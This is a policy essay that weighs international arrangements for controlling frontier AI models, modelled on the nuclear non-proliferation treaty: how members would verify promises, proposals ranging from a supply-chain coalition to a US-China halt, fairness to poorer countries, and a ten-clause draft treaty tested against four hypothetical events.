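Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they may share in peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the agency's safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors when they began around 1960.

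Belfield proposes the same exchange for AI chips. A country could import the most advanced chips only if its rules for AI developers met the standards of an international agency. The small number of suppliers makes this plausible. Goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

Access to hosted models could be part of the reward for restraint. A supplier can cut off that access immediately, whereas a country that has bought a reactor keeps it even after falling out with the supplier. This makes it easier to enforce a country's promise of restraint, but it also gives the country less reason to trust that its access will last, especially after the American order of June 2026.

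The trade also fits AI badly because the countries whose restraint matters have the least need for foreign models. Under the nuclear treaty, most of the restraint falls on states that lack the weapon. With AI, it would have to come from the few countries whose developers could publish a dangerous model. Belgium would gain a lot from guaranteed access but has little to withhold. China has much more to withhold, but it lacks chips rather than models, and supplying them would help it train the kind of models that worry the other members.

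A member can also leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A government that left an AI arrangement could let a company publish the weights of an already trained model the same day.

### What members could verify

Some promises, such as a promise not to publish a model's weights, are easy to check because breaking them is public. Anyone can see that the weights have been published, and can download and test them. Promises about what happens inside a company, or between two parties who both want secrecy, are harder to check.

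| Promise | How other members could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish a dangerous model | Watch the model-sharing sites | Copies that the developer gives privately to a customer or an intelligence agency |
| To vet users | Read the published terms and apply as a test customer | Exceptions for favoured customers, and resellers |
| To secure the weights | Send outside auditors | A theft that left no trace |
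| To keep a model below a threshold | Test it again | Abilities that no tester managed to draw out |
| To report misuse | Compare reports from several companies | Incidents that the developer hid or never noticed |

Private transfers are the hardest to detect. Kimi K3 fits on an ordinary hard drive, so satellites and customs officers would have nothing to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to detect forbidden research, and a few of them, such as paying informants, would also help detect private transfers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

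An arrangement could also allow surprise inspections, though the precedent is discouraging. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever done so. A government may hesitate to accuse another without the proof that an inspection is meant to provide.

Tests have a different limitation, because they can prove that a model is able to do something but not that it is unable. Suppose a model fails a task in all *n* attempts. The highest success rate *p* that remains plausible, at the usual 95% standard, satisfies

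(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After ten failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. After 100, it could be as high as 3%, which is enough for an attacker who can run the model a thousand times. These bounds apply only to the tools and prompts the testers used.

Once a copy of a model is outside its developer's control, members have no technical way to disable it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated the readiness of various measures and found no technical obstacle to limiting open releases or restricting access to selected users. It judged that securing weights would take significant effort, and that there were no working prototypes of models that run only on particular hardware or that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes.

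Rival states would also worry about revealing secrets while checking on each other. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that joint tests for weapons abilities could leak sensitive information, and consider it safer to cooperate on verification methods and shared protocols. They cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Similarly, American and Chinese researchers could develop a way to prove which version of a model a laboratory had tested, while each side kept its test questions secret.

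### Four proposals

The German Marshall Fund commentary argues for **a coalition of states that control the AI supply chain**. American companies make the strongest models, but Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are essential to the chip industry, so export controls depend on their cooperation. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked for a US-led coalition with binding rules on access to models.

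Some groundwork exists. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 24 signatories to Pax Silica, a non-binding American initiative on supply chains. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that nine governments, including the United States, agreed in November to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. Both concern supply chains, and neither is known to guarantee anyone access to a model.

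**An international agency** could instead certify countries, as *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes. National regulators would deal with the companies, which would keep trade secrets away from foreign inspectors, and the agency would check the regulators. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could also deny those countries chips. Governments normally have to act together to punish a violator. Under this proposal, a country would need to have the penalties in its own law to get certified, so they would apply unless governments acted together to waive them.

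The import ban is less workable now that programmers everywhere use AI, because a customs officer cannot tell which model helped write the software in a car. Published weights also cross borders without passing through customs. The chip controls remain a stronger threat.

**A reporting centre** would pass on warnings about dangerous capabilities without restricting anyone. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for the United States, modelled on the way researchers report software flaws. Anyone who discovers that a model has a dangerous ability would tell a coordinator, who would privately alert the agencies and companies able to prepare for it. Drafters of an international version would have to decide which governments to alert first, since a warning that a model can break into a certain kind of system is also useful to spies.

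The most ambitious proposal is **a halt led by the United States and China**. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would both have exceeded the 10²⁴ limit. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

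A halt would prevent the development of new dangerous models, but it could not recall the weights already in circulation. Scher and colleagues concede that it would forgo useful abilities, end the United States' lead and risk leaking secrets through inspections. They also acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and recent events support this. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* that the United States opposed new international structures for AI at the UN Security Council in September. EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) that Donald Trump rejected global AI regulation at a summit in Shenzhen in November.

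| Proposal | Effect on members' releases | Effect on an outsider's release | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain coalition | Restricts them if members add rules on models | Delays it by limiting chips | Partly under way |
| Certifying agency | Restricts them through national law | Threatens the outsider's trade and chips | Years away |
| Reporting centre | None | Gives defenders a warning | Could start soon |
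| US-China halt | Prevents stronger models | Prevents them if the two powers can enforce it | No support in Washington |

Governments can use more than one institution. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts several overlapping institutions with different members, and warns that dissatisfied states will turn to whichever one suits them best. A reporting centre and a small coalition on access seem the most practical place to start. A body with near-universal membership could take on narrower commitments, such as the ban on using AI to develop biological weapons that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

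### Slow, unfair or closed to the poor

Keeping the coalition small partly addresses the complaint that international bodies are slow. If each of nine members independently has a 5% chance of objecting, all nine agree 63% of the time, and at least two-thirds agree more than 99.9% of the time. But an outvoted member can leave, and if the United States left, the arrangement would no longer cover most of the restricted models.

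Critics can also object that the arrangement would protect whoever is already ahead. The nuclear treaty has drawn this complaint for decades, because the five recognised powers still have their weapons. An AI arrangement could apply the same thresholds to every developer and end a restriction once it no longer delays anyone. This would only partly answer the objection, because the rules would let companies keep selling models they host but would stop those that depend on publishing weights from doing the same.

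Poorer countries have the strongest grounds for complaint. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. In consultations for a UN meeting in July, governments ranked help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. China has noticed this, and while the G7 was discussing access for "trusted partners", its top diplomat called for a global AI cooperation organisation, as Stan (2026) reported in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*. In July, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create it.

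Trager and colleagues would keep the burden of membership low by having the agency monitor companies for countries that cannot do it themselves. A coalition on access could also send poorer members finished patches and pay for engineers to install them. Sierra Leone's signature on the Paris Declaration suggests that some poorer countries would join a safety agreement, but they would have less reason to stay if it brought them only obligations.

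### The choices behind ten clauses

Members would first have to define the threshold above which the rules apply. A limit on training computation is easy to state, but developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computation. A limit on capabilities addresses the danger directly but is harder to define. If the wording is vague, each government will interpret it in favour of its own companies.

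Members that recognise each other's tests can accept the verdicts or only the test records. Accepting verdicts saves more time, but it also gives a country with one big developer an incentive to run a lenient testing institute, since a pass there would count everywhere.

Minimum rules for vetting users and securing weights have to be strict enough that criminals cannot get access by applying in the most relaxed member country, but not so strict that they shut out independent researchers, as Wassenaar's did. The rules should explicitly exempt reporting flaws and responding to attacks from the start, whereas Wassenaar added such an exemption four years later.

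**Notice before release** is more useful the longer it lasts. Under the assumptions used earlier for defender-first windows, vetted defenders who receive a model 60 days before everyone else have a 27–30% chance of deploying protection before both the release and the first substitute, compared with 17% with 30 days' notice. But a long notice period also gives the developer's competitors time to catch up, so companies will be tempted to describe a new model as a minor update.

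O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to file too many misuse reports if they fear liability for leaving something out, and too few if they doubt that the law protects what they disclose. Members must decide which misuse counts as serious and promise not to use a company's own report as grounds for punishing it if the company reported promptly.

An agreement on **joint suspension** would need to specify who can switch a model off. A single government can act quickly but may do so on weak evidence, as the US Commerce Department did in June. A vote takes days, which may be too long if an attack is under way.

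A guarantee of access must bind the developer's government as well as the developer. Any government will insist on a national security exception, and it will probably decide itself when the exception applies.

Drafters can either shut non-members out or give them some of the benefits. Complete exclusion pushes non-members towards other suppliers, but if they get everything that members get, nobody has a reason to join.

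When substitutes for a restricted model appear, a review of the restrictions could start automatically or require a vote. Restrictions that continue by default may outlast their purpose because companies and officials get used to them, but if restrictions lapse by default, developers have an incentive to call every new release a substitute.

**Enforcement** depends on the odds of getting caught. Publication is always visible, so a penalty slightly larger than the company's gain would deter it. In the earlier example, that gain was $8 million. If members detect only one secret transfer in ten, the penalty has to exceed $80 million. The most likely failure is that members punish small countries and excuse the country that hosts the models.

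### One draft, four events

This draft settles those choices in about a page. Suppose nine countries sign it, including the United States, Britain, France and Japan.

| Clause | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| 1. Threshold | The rules cover any model that, without its safeguards, can complete a set attack on a realistic test network or give a novice significant help in making a biological or chemical weapon. |
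| 2. Tests | Members accept test records from any approved institute. Each may ask for one retest. |
| 3. Vetting and security | Developers check the identity and purpose of everyone who uses a dangerous ability, and outside auditors check the security of the weights. Nobody needs permission to report a flaw to the software's owner. |
| 4. Notice | Developers give 60 days' notice before publishing weights and 30 before a hosted launch. Vetted defenders get hosted access during that time. A two-thirds vote can postpone publication for six months. |
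| 5. Reports | Developers report theft, serious misuse and failed safeguards within 72 hours. Regulators may not base a fine on a prompt report. |
| 6. Suspension | The host country may suspend an ability for three days. A two-thirds vote can extend this by 14 days at a time. Vetted defenders keep their access. |
| 7. Access | Members' defenders get access on the same terms as the host country's. Cutting off a whole country takes 14 days' notice and a written reason. |
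| 8. Non-members | Any country that applies clauses 3 to 5 may join. Cloud companies in member countries also vet customers who use outsiders' models. |
| 9. Review | When comparable weights appear, members test them within 14 days. Restrictions on the abilities they match end after 30 days unless a two-thirds vote renews them. |
| 10. Enforcement | Each country fines its own developers for breaches. Members stop sharing notices and test results with a government that refuses to do so. |

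**A member's company wants to publish weights.** A French developer has a model that completes the test attack once its safeguards are off. It gives notice, a British institute confirms the result, and defenders start using the hosted version. Six members vote to postpone publication, and the company waits. The draft works so far, but the company is losing customers for a delay that may be short. France may vote differently next time or leave the arrangement. The other members could make either less likely by paying for their defenders' access to the postponed model.

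**An outsider publishes a comparable model.** Four months later, a Chinese company releases a model's weights. Members' cloud companies begin vetting customers who want to run it, but people with their own hardware can use it without vetting. Testers find that the Chinese model matches the French one at finding individual flaws but stalls halfway through the long attack, as GLM-5.2 did in Britain's tests. The restrictions on finding flaws therefore end under clause 9.

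This reveals a fault in the draft. A company that hosts its model can now offer flaw-finding to everyone and restrict the other abilities, but the French company can't separate them when it publishes its weights. It has to wait until somebody matches the most dangerous ability too. Members could accept this delay to prevent complete attacks, or let the company publish a version trained to be worse at such attacks, after testing whether fine-tuning restores the ability.

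**A safeguard fails.** A researcher finds a jailbreak in an American hosted model, and the developer reports it the next day. The United States suspends the affected ability for three days while testers compare the results with what other models can do. If the jailbreak adds nothing, as Anthropic's tests indicated for Fable 5, the suspension ends. If it adds a lot, six members can extend the suspension while the developer repairs the filter. The draft handles this event best because the model is on a server. If the same failure occurred in downloaded weights, members would have nothing to suspend under clause 6 and could only warn defenders.

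**A member is cut off.** During a trade dispute, the US government orders American developers to stop serving Japan. If it follows clause 7, Japanese defenders have 14 days to finish their scans, save the results and switch to an open-weight model. If it invokes national security and cuts off access the same evening, clause 10 allows the other members only to withhold notices and test results, which would hurt the United States much less than losing the models would hurt Japan.

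Japan and its partners have a stronger threat, which is to withhold equipment and materials that American chip companies need. Carrying it out would damage their own industries, and they may not be willing to do that over access to a model. The draft therefore gives Japan a good chance of an orderly exit in an ordinary dispute, but no guarantee of access in a serious one.
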